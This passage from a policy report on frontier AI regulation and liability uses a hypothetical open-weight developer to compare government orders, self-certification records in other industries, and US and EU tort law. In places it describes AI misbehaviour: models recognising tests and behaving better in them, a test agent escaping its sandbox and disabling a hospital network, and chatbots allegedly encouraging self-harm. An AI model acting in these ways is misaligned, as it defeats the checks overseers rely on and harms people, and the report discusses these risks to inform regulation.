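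Anthropic has conceded part of this. It told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough", Stanciuc reports. Cimino says the revision will make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. But requiring a lab to be able to shut down a model doesn't require it to do so, and Cimino doesn't say whether a state court could still order a shutdown.

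### Larkfield publishes on a Monday

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and Larkfield posts its transparency report and its weights together on a Monday morning. This is lawful because the report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release. Commerce's specialists read the report, and by Wednesday they are alarmed by the passage about the biologists. On Thursday the Secretary signs a provisional order without giving notice, and Larkfield takes down its download page within the hour. By then thousands of people have had the model for up to three days.

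Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce might need another week to write its case and a judge a few days to hear it, so the order would come about two weeks after the release. If Larkfield had kept the model on its own servers, the delay would be a real disadvantage, because the model could be misused for 14 days instead of three. The delay matters less with published weights, because anyone who has a copy can still pass it on after the order.

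An order arrives in time only if

n > r + d

where n is the number of days' notice the government gets before release, r is the time officials need to recognise the danger, and d is the time they need to obtain an order. In this example r + d is three days under the FRONTIER Act and 14 under Anthropic's draft. But the FRONTIER Act's rule on transparency reports allows n to be zero, and then no procedure is fast enough.

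Commerce might hear about the model in other ways. The FRONTIER Act would require Larkfield to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. If its staff used the new model for several months before release, Commerce should learn that it exists, but the summary needn't mention a plan to publish the weights. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would also have to keep an independent, government-licensed assessor, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If Larkfield has spent $4 billion, it wouldn't need an assessor.

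Anthropic's proposal may be stronger on this point. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's June framework covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Larkfield could well be covered, and an outside evaluator would then review its models regularly. But Larkfield would pick and pay the evaluator, who wouldn't need a licence, and the reviews might take place months before or after the release.

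SB 1047's March text would have required a developer to send the state either a certificate or a safety protocol before training began, which would have given the state much earlier notice. Congress could get a similar result with a smaller change, by requiring developers to file the transparency report 30 days before they publish a model's weights. Larkfield would still decide whether to release the model, but either kind of order could arrive before the weights were published. By the earlier estimate, the wait would cost the company about $20 million.

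## What self-certification has achieved in other industries

American carmakers have certified their own vehicles for more than half a century, and since 1958 the law has let food companies vouch for many of their own ingredients. Their record is some of the best evidence on how self-certification works in practice. The results seem to depend largely on five conditions:

- a measurable standard, so that two honest testers would usually reach the same answer
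- independent sampling, in which someone other than the maker tests some of the products
- a working recall, which gets dangerous products out of use
- a solvent maker, which can pay for recalls and damages
- traceable harm, so that investigators can connect an injury to the product that caused it.

The last two are close to the conditions that Shavell set for liability to work.

### Cars and their recalls

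The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for American cars, but it doesn't approve a vehicle before the manufacturer builds it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Motor Vehicle Safety*. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the standards and puts it on sale. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, and can order a recall if a car doesn't meet a standard. The recall law also covers safety defects, because a car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous fault.

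The Congressional Research Service credits federal standards, new designs and more automation for an 80 per cent fall in the US road fatality rate over six decades. Self-certification evidently didn't prevent this fall, but it may not have contributed much to it. European governments require approval before a new car model goes on sale, and their roads have also become much safer.

Recalls leave many vehicles unrepaired. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls of light vehicles between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarterly report on each recall, the major manufacturers had completed the recall work on 61 per cent of the vehicles. The yearly figure ranged from 52 per cent in 2015 to 69 per cent in 2022. The calculation excludes some vehicles, such as those that owners have scrapped or exported. If a company recalls 100,000 cars and 10,000 of them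 have been scrapped or exported, a rate of 61 per cent means that 54,900 have had the work done and 35,100 have not.

Newer cars are more likely to be repaired, possibly because their owners still take them to the dealer for servicing. About 80 per cent of cars were repaired when manufacturers offered the repair within 60 days of reporting the problem, but only about half were when manufacturers took a year. Many of the cars recalled for Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal at the driver, were old, and a shortage of replacement parts delayed repairs. Mercedes-Benz fixed 70 per cent of the cars in its other recalls but only 12 per cent in its Takata recalls. Completion has improved a lot since 2018, after NHTSA began coordinating the supply of parts and carmakers put more effort into reaching owners. Takata itself went bankrupt in 2017, but the carmakers were responsible for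 the repairs and could afford them.

Manufacturers also count their own repairs. NHTSA says it can't verify those counts, or the number of cars that companies deduct as scrapped or stolen. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accuses the agency of taking a hands-off approach and not enforcing its own reporting deadlines. About four in ten recalled vehicles remain unrepaired more than a year later, even though cars come closer than any other product here to meeting all five conditions.

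### The 737 MAX and delegated approval

The Boeing 737 MAX went through delegated approval, in which a public authority makes the final decision but relies on the company's own staff for much of the work. People sometimes cite the aircraft as a failure of self-certification, but Boeing couldn't have sold it without the government's permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted its certificate on 8 March 2017, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA had delegated many of the checks to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

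The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight, and the resulting crash killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances less than five months later, killing 157, as JURIST recounts in *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Regulators then grounded the fleet, which they could do quickly because airlines operated the planes and their locations were known.

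After an 18-month investigation, the committee's majority staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to Good Morning America, the staff found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty, partly to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The report came from one party's staff, and FAA head Stephen Dickson denied that the system was broken, though he accepted that it could improve.

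Congress tightened the system in December 2020 but didn't abolish delegation. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who does certification work on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with that work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a critical design feature.

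The case is therefore a warning about government approval as much as about letting companies assess themselves. An AI licensing office that couldn't hire enough specialists would be tempted to rely on the developer's specialists. It might then approve a model on much the same evidence that the developer would have used to certify it, and the public would probably trust the government's approval more than the developer's certification.

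### Food ingredients that companies approve for themselves

A company that wants to put a new additive in American food normally needs FDA approval. The law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), and a company can decide for itself, without having to tell the FDA, that an ingredient qualifies.

The written standard is demanding. A company that relies on scientific studies needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as it would for approval, according to FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*. The necessary safety data must also be public and support "a reasonable certainty of no harm", according to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the agency's economic analysis of a reform it proposed in August 2026. Larkfield's model would fail this standard because the experts who know it best can't agree with any confidence that it is safe.

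But hardly anyone checks whether companies meet the standard. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Food Safety* (2010) that the FDA generally knew nothing about decisions that companies didn't report to it. The agency hadn't told companies how to document their decisions or monitored whether they made them properly, and it hadn't systematically reconsidered older GRAS substances since the 1980s. Individuals and consumer groups petitioned the FDA 11 times between 2004 and 2008 about substances including salt and trans fats, but it had ruled on only one petition. It didn't withdraw GRAS status from partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, until 2015.

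GAO recommended that the FDA monitor companies' decisions through random audits or other means. GAO lists this recommendation as implemented because the FDA published guidance in 2017 encouraging companies to document their conclusions properly. The guidance may help companies that want to follow the rules, but it is a poor substitute for an audit. A peer-reviewed article, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020), found that the FDA had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

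The FDA now estimates that food contains between 1,000 and 3,000 substances that companies declared safe without notifying it. Companies have volunteered notices for another 1,309. Of the 1,215 the FDA has finished evaluating or stopped evaluating, it had no questions about 961 and found the evidence insufficient for 23. It stopped evaluating the other 231 at the companies' request.

A rejection rate below 2 per cent may understate how many notices had problems, because a company that expects a rejection can withdraw its notice first. Notification is voluntary, so the company can still sell the ingredient based on its own conclusion that it is safe. Companies that never sent a notice may also have weaker evidence than those that did. The basic problem with the regime is that it collects no records from these companies, so nobody knows.

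In March 2025 the US health secretary told the FDA to explore ending self-approval, but the rule the agency proposed in August 2026 would only require companies to notify it. *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies could sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA was reviewing it. The FDA would consider a company's failure to notify when choosing which substances to review, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). In *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026), Ronholm, of the advocacy group Consumer Reports, calls such enforcement weak and cites media reports in which agency staff warned that there are too few of them to carry out the rule.

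Even so, notification would be a real improvement. The FDA admits that it may currently learn of an unsafe ingredient only after a public health concern has emerged. But the requirement won't take effect soon. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) expects a significant legal challenge. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026), the rule would take effect 60 days after the FDA publishes the final version, and companies would then have another 18 months to comply. If the FDA published it in July 2027, companies would have to notify the agency from about March 2029, 19 years after GAO's audit.

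### Volkswagen's falsified tests

American regulators approve new cars' emissions before sale, but they rely heavily on the manufacturers' own tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

An independent laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same false result. Road tests exposed the problem. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for fraud, fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, regulators questioned Volkswagen, which offered technical explanations and a software update that didn't solve the problem.

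The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation on 18 September, according to Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025*. By then the cheating had lasted about seven years, and the researchers had published their findings 16 months earlier.

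Supporters of approval could fairly point out that regulators had been questioning Volkswagen for more than a year, but the company confessed when it stood to lose permission to sell its next models. Under pure self-certification, regulators would have had no permission to withhold. An AI law could give regulators similar power without licensing every model, by letting an authority delay a developer's next release until the developer has answered questions about the last one.

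Fines, settlements and repairs have cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion by most estimates. In the United States, a 2016 settlement required it to buy back or fix at least 85 per cent of the affected cars with 2.0-litre engines, or pay extra. The completion rate for ordinary recalls is far lower, at 61 per cent, but Volkswagen met its target, probably because it offered owners thousands of dollars as well as a repair.

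Volkswagen survived. It was still booking €0.1 billion of diesel costs in 2025, but DW (2026) reports that it made a net profit of €6.9 billion that year, its worst result since 2016. A penalty of €30 billion can't deter a company that expects a much smaller one, as Volkswagen apparently did. In *Key events*, part of a later annual report, Volkswagen Group says the matter had seemed manageable before the agency's announcement, partly because a law firm had advised that the American authorities had settled similar cases amicably.

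### Why the record is hard to read

The table sets the four cases against the five conditions and adds the two ways of releasing an AI model.

| | Cars | 737 MAX | Food ingredients | Volkswagen diesels | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Mostly | Partly | Partly: accepted tests, but no single number | Yes | No | No |
| Independent sampling | Yes | Partly: the FAA relied on Boeing's staff | Almost none | Yes, but at first only under conditions the cars recognised | Only with access from the developer | Yes, but only after release |
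| Working recall | Partly: 61 per cent | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Weak, because the FDA doesn't know what is on sale | Yes, with a binding target and payments to owners | Yes | No |
| Solvent maker | Usually | Yes | Varies | Yes | Depends on the developer and the disaster | Depends on the developer and the disaster |
| Traceable harm | Usually | Yes | Rarely, if the illness develops slowly | Pollution yes, illness no | Often, through the developer's logs | Rarely |

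If self-certified products injure fewer people than approved ones, the reason may be that lawmakers let companies certify the safer products, rather than that self-certification works better. For example, Congress exempted food ingredients from approval if experts generally recognized them as safe (GRAS), but it requires approval for new drugs, which are often dangerous.

Failures also attract more study than successes. House staff spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX, but Congress doesn't investigate aircraft with good safety records. The FAA delegated certification work on many other airliners, and American airlines had hardly any fatal crashes in the 2010s. Counting the successes would probably make delegation look better than it does in the inquiries. For food, the evidence could be biased in either direction. Most of the ingredients that companies never reported may be harmless,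 or some may be causing illnesses that nobody has connected to them.

All four industries also learned from accidents or violations that left society able to correct the mistake. The first 737 MAX crash warned regulators, although they didn't act in time to prevent the second. A frontier AI law is meant to prevent disasters that might kill thousands of people the first time they happen, so a regime that improves by studying its disasters would be a bad fit.

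### What carries over to AI models

A brake test has a required stopping distance, but AI models have no measurable standard yet. Developers choose their own passing scores, even under the EU's Code of Practice.

Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes also depends little on how it releases the model. Larkfield, which has $50 billion in assets, could pay for a $10 billion disaster but not for a pandemic. A small company that published dangerous weights might not be able to pay for either.

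Open-weight models may be easier to test independently than hosted ones. The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, and anyone with enough hardware can download Larkfield's weights and test exactly what other users have. Outsiders usually have to test a hosted model through the developer's servers. Larkfield could change the model after they finished, or recognise their accounts and give them a more cautious version. The European Commission's power to obtain access should reduce this problem, at least for the models it has time to examine. But when researchers find a danger in published weights, they can only warn people about it.

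Both kinds of model could also detect tests and behave better in them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, without anyone at the company intending it. If a model does this, an outside tester who repeats the developer's evaluation will get the same misleading result. Testers would need tasks that look like real use, the equivalent of driving a car on ordinary roads.

Harm is easier to trace with a hosted model because the developer has logs. Investigators may find a published model on an attacker's computer, but if the attacker has deleted it, they could have trouble showing that the attacker used it.

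AI models differ most from cars when it comes to recalls. Switching off a hosted model works better than recalling cars because nobody has to persuade owners to visit a dealer, but it wouldn't disable stolen copies of the weights.

Suppose instead that 10,000 people have downloaded the weights, and that Larkfield somehow matches the carmakers and gets 61 per cent of them to delete their copies. That leaves 3,900 people with the model. When a carmaker repairs 61 per cent of its cars, it removes roughly that share of the danger, because an unrepaired car can't make a repaired one dangerous again. Deleting 61 per cent of the copies of a model would achieve much less, because the people who agreed would mostly be those who never meant any harm, and any of the other 3,900 could send them the file again.

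## How a lawsuit against a model developer would work

People injured by a model may still be able to sue its developer when nobody can recall the model. Suppose a criminal downloads the weights of Larkfield's model, trains it to stop refusing requests, trains it a little further on hacking tools, and uses it to break into a hospital's network. Monitors fail during an operation, and a patient suffers brain damage. The police find the modified model on a rented server but never find the criminal. The patient sues Larkfield for negligence in an American court.

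*Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Washington discussion of rogue AI agents, lists what a claim like hers generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. Whether Larkfield owed her a duty is mainly a question for the judge. She has to prove that the other three elements are more likely than not to be true.

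### Duty and breach

A company whose activities create a risk of physical injury usually has a duty to take reasonable care towards the people at risk, but it usually has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Larkfield would argue that the case is about a crime, while the patient would argue that it is about Larkfield's own decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI is making an argument like Larkfield's in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The hospital patient has a somewhat stronger case because she complains about something Larkfield did rather than a warning it failed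 to give.

The plaintiff still couldn't be sure of winning the point. In a letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, Anthropic praised the bill for clarifying that, under tort law, developers of foundation models might share responsibility for foreseeable downstream harm. This suggests Anthropic thought existing law was unclear. Newsom vetoed the bill, so that clarification never took effect.

To prove a breach, the patient has to name something that a careful developer would have done differently. Suppose Larkfield spent two weeks fine-tuning the model to test its hacking abilities, while a rival spent two months on a similar model. She could fairly easily argue that Larkfield should have tested for longer, because six more weeks of tests would have cost little compared with the possible harm. It would be harder to argue that Larkfield shouldn't have published the weights at all, because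 Larkfield could point to the benefits of an open release.

### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The patient must also show that she would have escaped injury if Larkfield had been careful. If she relies on the missing tests, three things have to be true. Longer tests would have revealed the danger, Larkfield would then have kept the weights to itself, and the criminal would have failed without them. Suppose the chances are 70, 80 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the steps before it happened:

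0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34

Each step in her case is likely to be true, but all of them together are not, and she has to show that her case as a whole is more than 50 per cent likely. Juries don't normally multiply percentages, and some would find for her because each step sounds plausible, but Larkfield's expert witness would do the multiplication for them.

If she argues instead that publishing the weights was itself careless, she no longer needs the first two steps, and her chance rises to 60 per cent. She would therefore have the most trouble connecting her injury with the kind of carelessness that is easiest to prove.

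The last figure depends on what else the criminal could have used. If another open model was just as good at hacking, he would probably have succeeded without Larkfield's, and the patient would lose. Courts relax the rule when two causes operate at once, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house, but that exception doesn't cover a rival model the criminal never used. The March draft of SB 1047 avoided this problem by defining hazardous capabilities relative to a world with no covered models. Negligence law has no such rule, so each developer can argue that the criminal could have used another developer's model, even if all of them were careless.

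A claim over published weights is most likely to fail on factual causation. The evidence will sometimes be strong, for instance if Larkfield's model was far ahead of every other open model at the time of the attack. But that lead probably wouldn't last, and attacks may come years after a release.

### The intervening crime

Larkfield would also argue that only the criminal is responsible for the crime. A deliberate crime can relieve an earlier careless party of liability, but it normally doesn't if the likelihood of such a crime was the reason for taking care. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's front door open can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

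The argument is therefore mostly about what Larkfield could foresee. The general kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but not this particular hospital or criminal. Larkfield's own framework probably lists cyberattacks as a risk, and anyone who publishes weights knows that users can easily remove the refusals. In the Florida cases, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Larkfield would have trouble using that argument if its model planned and carried out the break-in itself.

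The criminal's changes to the model could help Larkfield more. If he spent months training it on stolen hacking tools, Larkfield could argue that he created the dangerous abilities. That argument would be weaker if he only removed the refusals, because the attack would then have used abilities that Larkfield had built. The speakers in Keith's report warned that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model. The law is uncertain even when nobody commits a crime. Tran gives the example of a company that builds a medical chatbot on a foreign developer's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the company's liability may be fairly clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled.

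### What the victims could recover

If the patient wins, the court adds up her medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. Suppose the total is $8 million. In many states the jury divides responsibility among everyone at fault, and each defendant may have to pay only its own share. A jury might assign 60 per cent to the criminal, 15 per cent to the hospital for running outdated software and 25 per cent to Larkfield. Larkfield would then pay $2 million, and the patient would never collect the criminal's $4.8 million. Other states would make Larkfield pay some or all of the criminal's share.

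The hospital might recover less than she does, even if it lost far more. In negligence cases, American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses, such as the income from a month of cancelled operations. This matters for AI because a large cyberattack may ruin many businesses without injuring anyone.

### Hosted models and agents

If the criminal had used the model through Larkfield's own servers, the patient would have better evidence. Larkfield's logs might show that its monitoring system flagged his account three times and that nobody closed it. This would make it much easier to argue that Larkfield had a duty and breached it. She would still have to show that closing the account would have stopped him, but he could have opened another or switched to a rival's model.

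Larkfield might try to pass the cost to a business customer whose account the criminal used. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider's new commercial terms, which make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can settle which of the two companies pays, but they don't bind a patient who never agreed to them.

Now suppose there was no criminal, and an agent Larkfield was testing escaped from the test environment and disabled the hospital's network while trying to finish its task. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts alone. Negligence doesn't require intent. Keith quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who says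 the lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". A court would ask whether Larkfield had isolated the test, watched the agent and reacted quickly. People have asked the same questions about OpenAI since its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The patient must still prove breach. If Larkfield took every reasonable precaution and the agent still escaped, she gets nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in the same Bloomberg report that existing law might leave nobody liable if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted.

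| | Modified open-weight model | Hosted model used by a criminal | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Disputed | Disputed, but stronger if the developer had warning signs | Fairly clear |
| Breach | Arguable | Often the strongest part, because of the logs | Main difficulty |
| Harm would not have happened anyway | Main difficulty | Depends on whether he had other models | Usually clear |
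| Intervening crime | Yes, and changes to the model | Yes | No |

### Product defects

Besides negligence, a victim could claim product liability, arguing that a product was defective and that the defect injured her. Bystanders can usually bring this claim as well as buyers. The patient would argue that a model has a defective design if anyone can remove its safeguards.

Larkfield would reply that model weights are information, not a product, and that the safeguards worked until the criminal removed them. American courts also often expect the victim to describe a practical, safer design. The obvious one is a hosted model, but Larkfield could say that this is a different product, since people who download weights want to run and change them themselves. A design claim can end up close to a negligence claim, because the court again has to decide what a reasonable developer would have offered.

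### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil wants liability not to depend on whether the developer was careless. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his long law review article, says that American law falls short in two main ways, by requiring proof of negligence and by greatly limiting punitive damages. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, Weil argues that developing frontier AI should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category to which courts already apply strict liability and which includes blasting with dynamite. Such activities are uncommon and can create large risks for other people even when done carefully.

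Weil's main reason for favoring strict liability is economic. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he says that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI, which is that training and releasing these models puts other people at risk. Under negligence, a developer that has done what the courts require doesn't pay for the risk that remains. Suppose Larkfield has done this, and there is still one chance in a thousand of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million. An engineer thinks of a new safeguard that costs $4 million and would halve the risk. No judge would have known to require it, so under negligence Larkfield has no legal reason to buy it. Under strict liability, Larkfield should buy it, because it would reduce expected damages by $5 million, which is more than it costs.

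Strict liability would also make causation easier for the patient to prove. She would only have to show that the attack would have failed without Larkfield's model, not what longer tests would have found or what Larkfield would have done about it. In the example, the attack was 60 per cent likely to have failed without the model. She would still lose if the criminal had an equally good alternative.

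Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue against giving liability so large a role. According to Weil, they think tort law can do only a limited amount to govern frontier AI and should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. The two positions are partly compatible, since a state can have both a regulator and strict liability. But lawmakers who expect to rely mainly on lawsuits may put less effort into building the regulator.

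A judge might also refuse to class AI with dynamite, because the traditional test takes into account how common an activity is, and millions of people use AI models every day, mostly without hurting anyone. Weil would have to answer that the relevant activity is building frontier models, which only a few companies do. That seems right for training a new model, but it is less convincing when a hospital clerk uses the finished model to write letters. Weil is highly confident about his description of current law and calls his proposals much more controversial, although he says that most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risks or the politics.

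Strict liability is hardest on developers who give their models away. Suppose a university laboratory is deciding whether to publish the weights of a useful model. If it publishes, the laboratory gains $1 million in grants, users gain $50 million, and the expected harm to strangers is $5 million. Society would be $46 million better off, but under strict liability the laboratory would expect to lose $4 million, so it keeps the model private. A company selling access to the same model could raise its prices to cover the $5 million, but the laboratory can't because it gives the model away.

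Defenders of strict liability could reply that a brain injury is just as bad when the software was free, and that the government could subsidise valuable open models instead of leaving victims to bear the losses they cause. This is fair in principle, but officials would have to decide which models deserved the subsidy, and liability is attractive partly because it avoids that kind of judgment. The objection to strict liability is also much weaker for a company like Larkfield, which probably publishes weights to gain customers, staff or influence.

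### Safety records as evidence

Before trial, the patient's lawyers could demand Larkfield's framework, test results and internal messages. These records can help either side.

Larkfield would use them to show that it took care: it hired outside experts, gave those experts the weights and recorded their work. If it followed its own framework and SB 53, it would say so, although courts generally treat compliance with a statute as a minimum, not proof of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have gone further by tying a developer's liability to the quality of its safety protocol.

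The patient would use the same papers to show what Larkfield knew. If a tester wrote that the model was still getting better at hacking when the two weeks ended, Larkfield would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. This gives a company a reason to stop testing early, but doing so is also risky. The patient can argue that stopping early was careless, and a company with no records would have no evidence to show the jury in its defense.

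Larkfield may also have broken a promise in its framework. The patient can't sue for breach of that promise, because Larkfield made no contract with her and she had never read the document. She can still show the promise to the jury as evidence of what Larkfield thought a careful developer should do. Breaking an internal rule doesn't prove negligence, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, but jurors are likely to take the breach seriously.

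One family is already using a developer's published rules in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a roughly 25-day schedule for stopping her medication, and that she died shortly after the last dose. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. The parents argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". They cite the rulebook as proof that a firmer safeguard was possible, so their argument doesn't depend on a broken promise. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court when the article was published.

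The hospital patient can't sue under SB 53, but the law doesn't stop her from suing for negligence. Most of the text of New York's and Illinois' laws comes from SB 53, and both seem to leave victims in the same position.

If Larkfield broke SB 53, she could argue that the violation was evidence of carelessness, which courts sometimes accept when a defendant has broken a safety statute. But SB 53 doesn't forbid a dangerous release. A misleading transparency report would violate the act, though she would still have to show that an honest report would have prevented the attack. That would be almost impossible if Larkfield published the report and the weights on the same day.

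### American cases and bills in late 2026

American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, which a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. The court allowed her product liability claim to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. But no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, because Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, as The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports.

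The question is now before a federal court in Florida. Field reports that OpenAI asked the court in October to dismiss three of the Florida State University suits, partly on the ground that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too. These suits are the closest current cases to the hospital patient's, because a user attacked strangers. But ChatGPT is a hosted model, so a decision about what OpenAI should have noticed in the gunman's conversations would give Larkfield little guidance on its duties after giving the weights away.

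Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Developers appear to have lost one possible defence, since according to Stan (2026), courts have refused chatbot companies the immunity that websites have for their users' posts.

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety, Stanciuc reports. But existing law may not make them liable, and members of both parties have proposed changing it.

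The oldest of these proposals is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that individuals could sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn, among other claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product. That could cover the criminal who retrained Larkfield's model. Larkfield could then blame the criminal, whom the patient could also sue but can't find.

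Hawley's newer bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, covers hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to apply reasonable safeguards. This rule is workable for a hosted agent, but if the weights are published, a court would have to decide whether a safeguard that anyone can remove is reasonable. If the court ruled that it isn't, a developer could hardly publish the weights of any model it knew was good at hacking.

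Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has drafted a bill that is closer to Weil's position. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

New Jersey's Assembly is considering Bill A5607, which would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users. According to Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, the bill would treat a chatbot as a product and hold its provider liable even if the provider had exercised all reasonable care. One committee approved the bill in October. The bill might help a family like the Wans, but it covers only an injury "to a user", so it would not help a hospital patient who had never used the chatbot.

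None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, lists company liability among the subjects of the bills Democrats are preparing.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including through the cloud. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

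The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, including when the company refuses to disclose. The company can then try to rebut these presumptions. Germany's version goes further by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and service providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A German court could therefore order the experts who tested Larkfield's model to disclose evidence, although they could withhold trade secrets.

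The hospital couldn't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. A patient can recover for physical injury and for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for lost money alone. The directive therefore wouldn't help the customers in an example from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), where JPMorgan leaves them to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

A patient who sued Larkfield over published weights would also face an exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Larkfield would claim the exclusion because it charges nothing for the weights. A court might well refuse, because a company with a turnover of $10 billion probably publishes a model for business reasons. If Larkfield's licence restricts how people may use the model, the patient could also argue that the model isn't open-source software. The university laboratory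 would have a much better claim to the exclusion, but a company that built the laboratory's model into a paid product could still be liable.

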